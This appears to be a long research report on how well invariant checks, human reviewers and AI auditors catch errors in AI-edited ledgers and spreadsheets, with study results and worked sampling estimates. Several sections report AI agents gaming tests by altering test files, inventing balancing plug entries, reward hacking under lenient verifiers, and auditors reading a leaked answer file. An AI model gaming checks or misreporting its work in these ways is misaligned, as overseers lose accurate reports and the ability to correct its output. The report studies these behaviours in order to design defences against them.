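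The formula makes no distinction among caught errors that the model doesn't repair. But it matters to an overseer whether an error still fails the check or the model has hidden it.

The choice of checker also affected the result. When Claude compared the values in its own workbook, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. This was a single run, and it doesn't separate the benefit of an independent checker from that of special training. Leni's maker ran the whole evaluation, and the 80.25% comes from a public leaderboard, not a run under the same conditions.

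There are probably two reasons this loop did no visible harm. The recalculated values show the model what its formulas produce, but don't give it a target figure to match with an invented number. Every task also had a correct answer, so the test couldn't show whether the loop discourages a model from reporting that a task is impossible.

### An allowed "cannot reconcile" outcome

A model that must return a file that passes the check has no honest way to handle documents that contradict one another. The obvious remedy is to let it stop, leave the ledger unchanged and report the discrepancy. The best evidence for this comes from coding agents given tests they can't pass legitimately.

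*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered software tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions, which the researchers counted as cheating. On one set of tasks, allowing repeated attempts with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% and honest success on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%. When agents could stop and flag the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

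*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested a similar option on eight newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It used nine coding problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected correct solutions. Agents could receive a tool for reporting faults, a written policy against gaming the tests, or both. Each row of the table covers 360 runs.

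| What the agent received | Runs in which it gamed the tests |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both measures, six of the eight models stopped gaming the tests entirely, and two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cases. The share of problems solved did not change significantly. Of the 154 reports, 153 named the actual fault in the test. Such reports could help an overseer of ledgers identify checks that raise false alarms, like the one that rejected the correct electricity figure in OfficeEditBench.

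The study is small, and some of the effect may come from the tool's instructions, which stated that reporting was always preferable to gaming, rather than from the tool itself. Such advice may well be necessary, because the agents could have mentioned a fault in their final answer without any tool. They did so in only 11.8% of runs, although they raised a concern in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44.3%.

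The wording of the option to abstain can greatly affect how often models use it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open language models and found that naming abstention as an option raised its use from 4% to 54% when the prompt gave no scoring rule. But the models did not abstain more when the prompt demanded greater confidence before answering. A high rate of "cannot reconcile" reports therefore doesn't mean the model has picked out the right cases.

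Models can also miss a contradiction while doing a calculation. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models tax cases in which two facts conflicted, for example that a couple filed both jointly and separately in the same year. The models could return a blank instead of an amount. The four most accurate models did so in at most 15% of the 108 cases, and usually gave the answer to the original case, which had no conflict. When asked separately only to check the facts, the same four models identified 75 to 83% of the contradictions.

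Sadowski and Chudziak then blocked the answer whenever the separate check reported a contradiction. All six models now withheld an answer in 70 to 83% of the contradictory cases. False alarms lowered accuracy on the normal cases by at most 5.1 points. An overseer could follow the same order for a ledger and check whether the source documents agree before reporting any difference in the totals. Most of the contradictions in this test were obvious, and the models did worse on subtler conflicts, such as whether a child counts as a dependant.

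### Evidence for every balancing entry

A plug entry has no receipt behind it, so another response is to require a source document for every entry that a model adds or changes after a failed check. A fixed program can enforce this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) describes a validator that rejects records with missing evidence, references to evidence that doesn't exist, or unresolved exceptions. It gave the expected decision on all 33 invented test records, 31 of which were deliberately invalid. According to the study, the validator confirms that evidence is present and properly linked, but not that it is true.

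FinBalance shows why a citation alone is weak protection. Gemini 3 Flash nearly always cited a document, but often the wrong one. Stronger citation instructions lowered the share of wrong citations by only 1.4 points. Giving the model only the relevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points, so the main difficulty was choosing among similar documents.

A stricter rule would require the entry's amount, date and supplier to match the cited document, and would not let one receipt support two payments. In the poster example, the invented bus fare would fail because there is no receipt for 10.00, and the altered train tickets would fail because their receipt is for 80.00. This works only if the receipts are stored where the model can't create or edit them.

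A soft check can also flag any change that exactly equals the difference reported in the failure message. The check has to be soft because a genuine correction often equals that difference too, as the missing 10.00 for the posters did.

### Rules that the editor cannot change

A model with write access can also make a check pass by changing the check. In ImpossibleBench, over 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on one set of tasks consisted of altering the tests, although the instructions prohibited it. Making the tests read-only prevented this and preserved honest performance, but agents could still game the tests in other ways. The restriction reduced cheating less for the OpenAI models, which used a wider range of methods.

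Gomez's results also support adding a technical barrier. With the tool and policy combined, 15 of the 19 remaining cases involved changes to test files. Instructions had stopped nearly all the other gaming, and file permissions could have prevented these changes. For a ledger, the rules, tolerances and bank figures should be kept outside the model's workspace, like the fixed edit contracts in RevGuard.

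### Checks kept out of feedback and training

A check can give a model feedback on individual edits, but it can also change the model itself if it is used in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the program accepts some wrong answers, training can reinforce those too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared an overly lenient checker with an exact one. The lenient checker led to worse true performance in every repeated run, and the difference was statistically significant in most.

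*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that if the checker's verdicts are the only information about correctness, nobody can tell from the training records which accepted answers are wrong. To identify them, an overseer needs a separate source of information about correctness.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of graders that took no part in training. When a strong AI grader provided the rewards, the panel still rejected 15 to 21% of the newly credited points in medicine and 19 to 28% in science. With a weak grader, performance on an outside medical benchmark peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. These graders were AI models, so the rates don't carry over to exact checks such as double-entry balance. For a ledger, the risk is in what the exact checks leave out, because a model trained only to produce balanced entries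 gets the same reward for a balanced plug entry as for a correct one.

An overseer can apply the same idea to everyday editing by hiding some checks from the model. The charity could tell the model when an entry doesn't balance or the closing bank balance is wrong, but not show it the line-by-line comparison with the bank statement. If the model raises the train tickets to 90.00 to close the gap, the bank balance check passes but the comparison fails, because the bank paid 80.00. The hidden check has to test something the visible ones don't, or a forced repair will pass it as well.

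The drawback of holding checks back is that the model can't correct errors it isn't shown. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered honest performance. When a held-back check fails, the result should go to a person, because returning it to the model would turn the check into feedback for the next attempt.

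## How human reviewers compare

An edit that fails a check, or passes one that may have missed something, usually goes to a human reviewer, but people also miss errors. In experiments since the 1990s, individuals searching a spreadsheet for errors usually found between half and three-quarters of them.

### Spreadsheet inspection experiments

Most of these experiments use planted errors, so the researchers know how many there are to find. In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (1993), Galletta, Abraham and colleagues gave 30 certified public accountants and 30 business students six small spreadsheets with up to two errors in each. The participants found about 55% of the errors, although the researchers considered the errors simple and conspicuous. The accountants did better on accounting errors, but experienced spreadsheet users did no better than novices on faulty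 formulas.

In a later experiment, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, asked 113 business students to find eight errors on a single page. The students found about half. Those with a printout found more than those using a screen, but took longer. Seeing the formulas as well as the results made no noticeable difference.

Extra reviewers help less than one might expect. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 undergraduates look for eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% and groups 83%. The groups never found a new error. They only pooled what their members had already found, and one group lost an error along the way. If each member had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, three members would together find

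1 − (1 − 0.63)³ = 95%.

The groups fell short of this because people tend to miss the same errors. The work was also slow. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), the students took about 45 minutes to inspect some 20 different formulas, and they found a smaller share of the errors in longer formulas.

*An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) compared 13 professionals, mostly accountants, with 34 accounting and finance students. Participants had to correct 42 errors planted in a workbook with three worksheets. The professionals took an average of 28 minutes and the students 36.

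| Type of error | Planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical, such as a misspelling | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| Breach of a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% |

The clerical figures are low partly because most of the professionals thought these errors irrelevant. The professionals corrected 85% of the rule breaches, which included overtime pay for employees who weren't eligible for it. The instructions stated the overtime rule, so a program could have caught every such payment.

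Reviewers may also notice an error but fail to fix it. One formula took its figure from the wrong cell on another worksheet. 38% of the professionals corrected it, and another 46% noticed the error but replaced it with a different error. The checks should therefore run again after a person repairs a failed edit.

### People and software on the same spreadsheets

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Aurigemma and Panko (2010) avoided this problem in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* by using 44 income forecasts in which students had made 97 errors of their own. Other students inspected one forecast each and together found 54 of the errors (56%).

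Five more students then ran Excel's Error Check and Spreadsheet Professional on the same files. They knew where the errors were and judged only whether each program had flagged them helpfully. The programs did so in 5 of 970 opportunities, or 0.5%. Most of the errors were planning mistakes, in which the student who made the error had the wrong calculation in mind. Human reviewers found 48% of these and 69% of the slips in carrying out a correct plan.

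Both programs look for suspicious patterns in any spreadsheet and have no rules about the particular document, so the 0.5% figure is not an estimate for invariant checks. A check written for these forecasts could have tested, for example, whether profit equalled revenue less expenses.

Aurigemma and Panko also review a 2004 thesis by Warren Anderson, in which 65 people and 11 programs searched a spreadsheet for 15 planted errors. The table shows some of the results.

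| Planted error | Found by people | Found by programs |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Incomplete range in a formula | 52% | 55% |
| Incorrect range in a formula | 57% | 9% |
| Variable left out of a formula | 58% | 18% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| All 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

A number stored as text looks normal on the screen, so people rarely notice it, but a program can detect it by reading the cell's type. The programs had nothing to compare the typing error with.

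Aurigemma and Panko discuss a third study, of 50 spreadsheets from real businesses, in which software did much better. Automated tools found about 80% of the known errors, and people who read the remaining formulas found another 18%. But the inspectors spent only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and didn't talk to its author, so they may have missed many planning mistakes. These percentages exclude errors that both the people and the tools missed.

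### Reviewing the work of AI agents

Someone reviewing an AI agent's work, unlike a participant in a spreadsheet-inspection experiment, has not been told that the work contains errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this situation with 36 people and a coding agent. Each person completed six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two. In the other two, it passed the checks but had a silent defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

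Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). Experience helped, with beginners fixing 17% and advanced programmers 57%. Few people simply accepted the passed checks. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something more, such as running the code again or asking the agent to check it, but much of this could not have exposed the defect:

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Any evaluation beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
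| Evaluation of a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Defect recognised | 30 |
| Defect fixed by this route | 26 |

Two people fixed a defect without going through all these stages. In one task, which resembles bookkeeping, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge didn't reveal the error, but a test with a charge and an equal refund revealed it immediately, because the balance should have been zero.

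The reviewers' confidence didn't indicate their accuracy. In 34 of the 43 task attempts where a reviewer missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative. Reviewers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't, though part of the difference is probably the time the repair took.

Showing reviewers the individual changes may help. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an Excel agent that pauses after each step and displays the formula it used. Sixteen people did financial tasks with this agent and with one that returned finished work. They detected an average of 2.12 problems per session with the step-by-step agent and 1.75 with the other. With the step-by-step agent, they also explained what the agent had done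 in more detail, but they completed about the same share of the work (53% and 50%). With only 16 people, the difference in detection could easily be due to chance.

Sabouri and colleagues also suggest a "semantic diff", which shows the operation behind a change rather than every cell it affects. If one formula fills 500 cells, the reviewer reads one formula. This suits AI editors because they can repeat the same error throughout a spreadsheet, as *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) points out.

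Outside the laboratory, most people say they check AI output at least sometimes, but fewer say they check all of it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults, and about 75% of those who answered the question said they checked at least sometimes. Of the developers surveyed in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25.0% said they read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99.1% had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

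Checking also adds work. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that an AI assistant made reading code more demanding, because people had to assess the assistant's answers as well as the code. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed developers over time and found that they shifted from writing code towards verifying it. Some said that checking was a growing burden, and others said they had become less cautious.

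### People and checks by type of error

No published study appears to have tested people and invariant checks on the same AI-edited ledgers. The next table therefore combines what checks can do by design with the closest available figures for people, which come from different documents and kinds of participants.

| | Checks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slips | Catch every slip that breaks a tested sum | Corrected 63 to 79% of formula errors |
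| Broken references | Catch references to missing records but not to the wrong record | Found 52 to 57% of wrong formula ranges |
| Omissions | Catch missing records if a count or the old version is available | Found 58% of variables left out of a formula |
| Misclassification | Catch it only if a rule covers the case | No rate for ledgers; found 48% of planning mistakes |
| Unauthorised changes | Catch every change outside the edit contract | No measured rate |
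| Time | Usually less than a second per edit | About two minutes per formula |
| Consistency | Same result every time | 16 of 36 people fixed one silent defect and missed another |
| Fatigue | None | Find fewer errors when they read faster |

In the first three rows, a program with the right rule or record does better than a person and costs almost nothing to run. People help most with misclassification, although a single reader probably misses a large share of those errors too. A bookkeeper who knows the charity and has the receipts might do better than students reading someone else's forecast.

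People are also poor at noticing omissions, but they can ask about something they expected to see. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) gives the example of a developer who forgets one of a company's ten important costs. The omission leaves no gap in the spreadsheet for a program to find, but someone who knows the business may ask why rent, for example, isn't listed.

Fatigue limits how much people can review in a day. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) recommends inspections of no more than about two hours and 200 lines, a limit borrowed from software engineering. Thorough inspection of a large model therefore takes many hours. Aurigemma and Panko report that commercial inspections averaged about 50 hours per person, with teams of three to five.

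### Whether a passed check makes reviewers careless

A green check mark next to an edit could make a reviewer less careful. The best evidence for this comes from a randomised experiment in *Spreadsheet Debugging* (Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues, 2021), in which 59 people looked for nine faulty formulas in a real company's spreadsheet. One group worked without help. A second group had a tool that highlighted only four of the nine faults. A third group had the same tool, but had to acknowledge its limits before starting and saw a reminder when they tried to finish.

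| Group | Faults found (of 9) | Correct cells wrongly marked | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 5.60 | 2.40 | 11.3 |
| Tool | 4.05 | 0.05 | 6.4 |
| Tool and warnings | 6.26 | 3.15 | 10.9 |

People who used the tool without warnings during the task found fewer faults than people without the tool, and stopped much sooner. Almost all of them found exactly the four highlighted faults. They were more confident than the warned group that the tool had helped them find everything. The user manual had told both groups with the tool about its limits, so a notice in the manual was not enough. Warnings during the task restored the lost effort. The difference between the warned group and the group without a tool was not statistically significant.

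A simple formula shows when this kind of carelessness outweighs the benefit of the checks. Let *d* be the checks' detection rate, *h* the detection rate of a person working without them, and *h*′ the person's detection rate on errors the checks have missed. Together, the checks and the person find

*d* + (1 − *d*)*h*′.

If the person ignores everything that passes, *h*′ is zero and the total is *d*. In Mukhtar and colleagues' experiment, *d* was 44% (four of nine) and *h* was 62%, so the tool made things worse. If the checks catch 60% of errors and the person alone would catch 50%, the checks are an improvement even if the person stops looking. But for a type of error that the checks rarely catch, such as a wrong account, they do almost nothing to make up for any loss of care.

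Other research supports the idea that people miss what a system doesn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this effect in aviation and monitoring work. It also cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when that took extra effort.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found over-reliance on automated advice in nine studies but not in four others. Those four studies all used experts on tasks from their own field, and three more studies with experts on realistic tasks found only weak effects. Mukhtar and colleagues recruited online workers who had no stake in the spreadsheet, so a treasurer who is answerable for the accounts may be less likely to over-rely on automated advice.

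In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) set an AI tool's error rate at 10, 30 or 50% in an experiment with 577 people. Those who saw more errors used the tool less.

Invariant checks may make reviewers less alert to the remaining errors, because they remove the most obvious ones, which would otherwise prompt closer review. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. The study also can't isolate the effect of passing the checks, because every silent defect passed them and there was no comparison group without checks.

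A passed check probably makes some reviewers less careful, and the wording of the result matters. A reviewer who sees only a green mark may assume the whole edit is right. A message such as "The entry balances. No check has tested the choice of account" shows the reviewer what still needs checking. Kelley and colleagues found that people disliked general warnings about AI mistakes but responded better to advice to check the results, which also supports using a specific message.

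Flags can mislead people as well. Panko describes a study in which students with a grammar checker made more grammatical errors than students without one, because they often accepted its wrong suggestions. Similarly, a reviewer who trusts a false alarm could change a correct entry to a wrong one.

### Dividing ten review hours among 1,000 edits

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 AI edits a day and five reviewers with two hours each, or 600 minutes in total. As in the earlier example, 100 of the edits are wrong, and the checks stop 60 of these without raising false alarms. Assume a reviewer needs four minutes for an edit that fails the checks, because they have to find the cause, and three minutes to compare a passing edit with its receipt.

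Reviewers should check failed edits first, because every one contains an error. They should then check passing edits with large amounts, where a single mistake could be costly, and spend the remaining time on a random sample of the other passing edits.

| Group | Edits | Minutes | Wrong edits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed a check | 60 | 240 | 60 |
| Passed, above 5,000.00 | 20 | 60 | 1 |
| Passed, in the random sample | 100 | 300 | 4 |
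| Passed, not reviewed | 820 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 65 |

Without checks, the same people could read 200 randomly chosen edits, which would include about 20 wrong ones. With checks, they find 65 wrong edits, and about 35 remain among the edits nobody reviews.

False alarms quickly reduce the time reviewers have for sampling. If the checks also failed 45 correct edits, reviewers would need 180 minutes to review them and could sample only 40 edits instead of 100. At the 39.4% false alarm rate from the earlier example of 100 checks, reviewing the failed edits alone would take nearly 28 hours.

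The sample has to be random. If reviewers choose the edits that look odd, they may find more errors, but the result won't represent the other edits. A program should draw the sample after the edits are complete, so that the editing model has no access to the selection while it works. The fixed limit of 5,000.00 is easier to avoid, since recording a payment of 8,000.00 as two of 4,000.00 takes it out of the high-value group. The random sample will still include some of these entries.

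### Estimating the errors that checks miss

The reviewers found 4 errors in 100 sampled edits, so the best estimate of the error rate among the other passing edits is 4%. With *p* for that share, *n* for the sample size and *z* = 1.96, a 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For one day, this gives a range of 1.6 to 9.8%, which would mean 14 to 91 wrong edits among the 920 passing edits below the limit.

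The same sample gives the detection rate of the checks. If *F* is the number of wrong edits that failed, *H* the number found among the high-value passes and *N* the number of other passing edits, then

*d* = *F* / (*F* + *H* + *Np*) = 60 / (60 + 1 + 36.8) = 61%.

The range around this figure is wide after one day's sample and narrows as more days are sampled. The table assumes every day has the same results.

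| Period | Sampled edits | Wrong | Error rate among other passes | Detection rate of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 4 | 1.6 to 9.8% | 40 to 80% |
| 5 days | 500 | 20 | 2.6 to 6.1% | 51 to 71% |
| 20 days | 2,000 | 80 | 3.2 to 5.0% | 56 to 66% |

A day's sample with no errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low, because even if 3% of passing edits were wrong, about one sample in 20 would contain no errors. Samples from different days can be combined only while the model, the checks and the kind of work stay the same.

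These intervals assume that the reviewers find every error in the sample, which the inspection experiments make doubtful. If they find only 60%, the true error rate is 4% ÷ 0.6 = 6.7%, and the checks' detection rate falls from 61% to about 49%. The organisation therefore also has to measure what share of errors its reviewers find.

To estimate how many errors reviewers miss, two people can read the same edits independently. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first person found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests that the first person catches 60% of errors and that there are 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 in total. Together they found 16 different errors, so about four remain. The real number remaining is probably higher, because two readers tend to miss the same errors, as Panko's groups did.

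Another way to estimate reviewers' detection rate is to add edits with known errors to their queue and remove them before they reach the ledger. If reviewers find 12 of 20, their detection rate is probably between 39 and 78%. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert during long runs of correct edits, though Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test this. The planted errors should resemble those that pass the checks, such as a plausible but wrong account, because a reviewer who spots every misplaced decimal point may still miss a banner recorded under travel.

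## AI auditors compared with fixed rules

In the earlier example, five reviewers had time to read only 120 of the 940 edits that passed the checks. An AI auditor is a second model that looks for errors in a finished document without editing it. It could read all 940 edits, and it might also detect errors of judgement, such as the banner recorded under travel. Its usefulness depends on how many errors it finds that the rules miss and how many correct entries it flags.

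### Measuring an audit in fines

*Priced, not passed* describes malha, a test environment that compares AI auditors with fixed rules on the same books. A program generates a year of records for an invented Brazilian company, including invoices, a journal, trial balances and two tax filings. It then plants defects and recalculates the figures that depend on them, so a defect carries through to the totals as a real one would.

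The original rules can detect 11 of the 15 types of defect, including unbalanced entries, duplicate postings and invoices missing from a filing. The other four are substantive: costs in the wrong period, tax credits the company can't claim, amounts left in a temporary account, and private spending recorded as a business expense.

The score is the money an audit would cost the company through its mistakes:

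*L* = Σ *E*(*d*) + 250*n*.

Here *E*(*d*) is the expected fine for a missed defect *d*, and *n* is the number of false alarms. Each false alarm costs 250 reais (R$250), the assumed price of investigating it. For a substantive defect, the expected fine is 1.75*pv*, where *v* is the amount involved and *p* is the chance that the tax authority audits the company. The main results assume *p* = 15%, so missing a false tax credit of R$40,000 has an expected cost of R$10,500, the same as 42 false alarms.

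### The first study

The first study used 30 companies, each with one defect that the rules could detect and one substantive defect. Two AI agents, one from Google's Gemini family and one from DeepSeek, audited every company three times, with up to 60 tool calls per audit.

| Method | Rule-detectable defects found | Substantive defects found | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0% | 0% | R$24,360 |
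| DeepSeek agent | 53.3% | 28.9% | R$13,955 |
| Gemini agent | 57.8% | 57.8% | R$12,331 |
| Rules | 93.3% (28 of 30) | 0% | R$9,140 |
| Rules and Gemini agent combined | At least 93.3% | 57.8% | R$5,073 |

The Gemini agent found both defects in 52 of 90 audits. In the other 38, it used up its tool calls without reporting anything, so its two detection rates are identical. It raised no false alarms. Its average loss was higher than that of the rules, but the difference was not statistically significant. The DeepSeek agent did significantly worse than the rules.

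The combination did much better than either part because the rules and the agent missed different defects. On its own, the Gemini agent lost more from rule-detectable defects (R$7,099 per company) than from substantive ones (R$4,723). The researchers calculated the combined figure from completed audits and did not run the two together.

The agents' results are probably too good because of a data leak. The agents could open a file that listed the types of defect in each company, and they had read it in most of the audits that the researchers later inspected. The researchers also tested another model, GLM-5.3 Flash, in this set-up on a second group of companies. Removing the file raised that model's average loss from R$23,987 to R$35,155. The first study therefore can't show how well the agents audit, though the leak doesn't affect the result for the rules.

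### Rules as an optional tool or a first pass

The agents had a tool that ran the rules, and the prompt mentioned it, so they could have matched the rules on rule-detectable defects just by calling the tool and reporting the results. But in 38 to 42% of audits, the agent ran out of calls without reporting anything.

An optional check helps only if the agent calls it, understands the result and reports it in time. In later rounds, a program ran the rules and recorded their findings before the agent started. This used none of the agent's tool calls, and the findings counted even if the agent did nothing afterwards.

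The program made an exception for gaps in a numbered sequence, which it passed to the agents as warnings they had to confirm. A mismatch between the tool's description and its code made 228 of 243 confirmations fail, so the agents reported none of the gaps, although the rules had found all of them. After the researchers fixed the mismatch, one agent reported the gap in 11 of 12 audits. Findings from hard checks should therefore not need a model's approval.

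### Stronger rules

The second round used 30 new companies and added four types of defect that were visible only in scanned documents, such as leisure items on a business travel receipt. The best agent, GLM-5.3 Flash with access to the page images, started from the original rules' findings and greatly reduced the rules' losses.

The researchers then wrote four more rules, one for each substantive defect in the books. One compares a document's date with the month in which the company recorded it. The table shows the average loss per company at three levels of scan quality. "Text recognition" means ordinary software that turns a scanned page into text for the rules to search.

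| Method | Clean scans | Slightly degraded | Badly degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | R$15,719 | R$15,719 | R$15,719 |
| Original rules with text recognition | R$6,241 | R$7,991 | R$11,070 |
| Original rules, then the best agent | R$5,699 | R$6,447 | R$5,986 |
| Stronger rules with text recognition | R$108 | R$1,858 | R$4,937 |

The stronger rules had the lowest average loss throughout, but their advantage over the agent was not statistically significant on badly degraded scans. They found every case of the four substantive types on clean scans.

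These results overstate how well the rules work, though. The researchers wrote the four new rules after studying failures on the same 30 companies. The rules also use the same keyword list as the program that plants the defects. A real bookkeeper who records a private dinner as a business expense won't necessarily use a word from that list.

### A hybrid and a transcriber

The third round had 60 new companies with 123 planted defects. GLM-5.3 Flash again did all the AI work, auditing each company once. This time the researchers also tested a hybrid, in which the agent started from the stronger rules' findings. The table shows the results on badly degraded scans.

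| Method | Average loss per company |
|---|---|
| Original rules | R$12,768 |
| Original rules, then the agent | R$7,458 |
| Stronger rules with text recognition | R$4,514 |
| Stronger rules, then the agent (hybrid) | R$3,835 |
| Stronger rules with text recognition on cleaned-up scans | R$2,059 |
| Stronger rules on pages transcribed by the model | R$682 |

The hybrid added 9 correct findings and 123 false alarms to what the stronger rules had found. Its average loss was R$679 lower than that of the rules alone, but its loss was higher in 45 companies and lower in only nine. The nine correct findings avoided about R$71,500 in expected fines, while the false alarms cost R$30,750 at R$250 each. The hybrid therefore lowers the average loss only if a false alarm costs less than about R$581 (71,500 ÷ 123). At R$1,500, the study's alternative cost, it would lose R$1,883 more per company than the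 rules alone.

The prompt may have caused some of these false alarms, because it included a statement that rejected findings carried no penalty. Nobody checked the false alarms by hand, so a few may have been reasonable questions about odd-looking invented data.

The cheapest method used the model only to transcribe each page once, and the stronger rules then searched the text. They found 121 of the 123 defects, as many as they found with a perfect transcript. This method cost less than the hybrid for 54 companies and more for none. The result suggests that poor text had limited the rules, but it isn't a clean comparison between reading and auditing, since the agent saw smaller images and had to use tool calls to look at them.

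All the results of this round are exploratory. The researchers had committed in advance to treating the round as a confirmatory test only if their own checking program could verify every planted defect, and it missed the same two defects as the rules. Leaving out the two affected companies didn't change any of the conclusions.

The researchers also ran a test meant to favour the agent. On 30 more companies, they reworded four types of defect to avoid the rules' keywords. The agent's average loss was R$7,912, against R$15,426 for the stronger rules. The rules lost more because they missed the 15 cut-off errors discussed in an earlier section, which used a new date format. Adding a second date pattern would fix this. Without the date errors, the agent's average loss was higher than the rules', but the difference was not statistically significant. In the three types where the meaning had to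 be understood, the agent found 20 of 45 defects and the rules found none, though the agent also raised 47 false alarms in this test, compared with two for the rules.

The later rounds tested only inexpensive models, so a stronger model might find more errors with fewer flags. The study also did not compare the models with human accountants.

### Detecting an error and identifying it

An older study shows how much an audit involves beyond noticing an error. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 financial statements from large listed companies, along with invented transactions that should add up to the figures. The researchers had removed or added a row, changed a number, or moved an item to the wrong category. GPT-4 did better, with the following results.

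| Task | One error | Several errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that the statement is wrong | 100% | 100% |
| Name the type of error | 89.9% | 75.2% |
| Find the row | 73.7% | 58.7% |
| Cite the right accounting standard first | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| Complete every stage of the audit | 4.1% | 3.0% |

The last row is low partly because the corrected table had to match the reference almost exactly. Both models also accepted every correct statement, probably in part because GPT models had generated both the transactions and the errors. Current models are far stronger, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

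Newer models can do much worse on correct documents when they lack the underlying transactions. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) asked models whether the figures in annual statements from 43 large US companies agreed with one another. The main comparison had 43 clean statements and 62 with a planted error. Nine of the 14 complete test runs flagged 95 to 100% of the clean statements. One run flagged no clean statements and found every error, but its detection rate fell to 79% when the figures had realistic rounding. Panda points to missing lines in the statements and to assumptions that the prompt encouraged.

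### Finding a broken rule

A model can also miss an error when it is given the rule. Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DecisionPivot*, mainly with decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give each one a probability. In one task, the model reads 10 to 24 records and six to nine written rules, then names the broken rule or answers that none is broken. In another, it compares two ledgers and picks the entry that doesn't reconcile.

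The cases come in groups, and the cases within each group differ in a small detail, such as one changed amount. A model gets credit for a group only if it answers every case correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. The table shows the share of groups that each model solved.

| Model | Broken record rule | Unreconciled entry |
|---|---|---|
| SL-27B AutoThink, which reasons when unsure | 94.0% | 87.6% |
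| GLM-5.3, lowest reasoning setting | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| SL-27B Instant | 54.7% | 42.8% |
| Perplexity Decider | 50.0% | 41.3% |
| Kev 27B | 41.3% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 15.3% | 28.9% |

Reasoning before answering appears to matter a lot. The two SL-27B models come from StartLux, the company that built the benchmark, so their lead needs independent confirmation. The cases are also artificial. But a fixed program is better suited to this kind of work, because the benchmark's own answers came from one. For each task, a researcher who had not read that program wrote a second one, and the two agreed on all 600 answers.

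Several models also wrongly reported problems in correct cases. Across 12 of the benchmark's tasks, Kev 27B correctly answered 77.5% of the cases with a planted problem, but only 56.5% of those without one. An overseer should therefore test an AI auditor on both correct and faulty documents, in roughly the proportions expected in use.

Deliberate deception is hard for both rules and models to detect. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) uses real company filings from US enforcement cases, whose misstatements look plausible and seem to comply with the rules. Strong models had limited ability to detect them.

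### When the editor and the auditor make the same mistakes

An AI auditor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the editor. Suppose it chooses an account for each edit without seeing the editor's choice, and a program flags the edit if the two differ. A wrong account then escapes only if both models choose the same wrong one. Let *c* be the share of the editor's errors on which the auditor is also wrong, and *s* the share of those cases in which both choose the same wrong account. The share of errors missed is

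*m* = *cs*.

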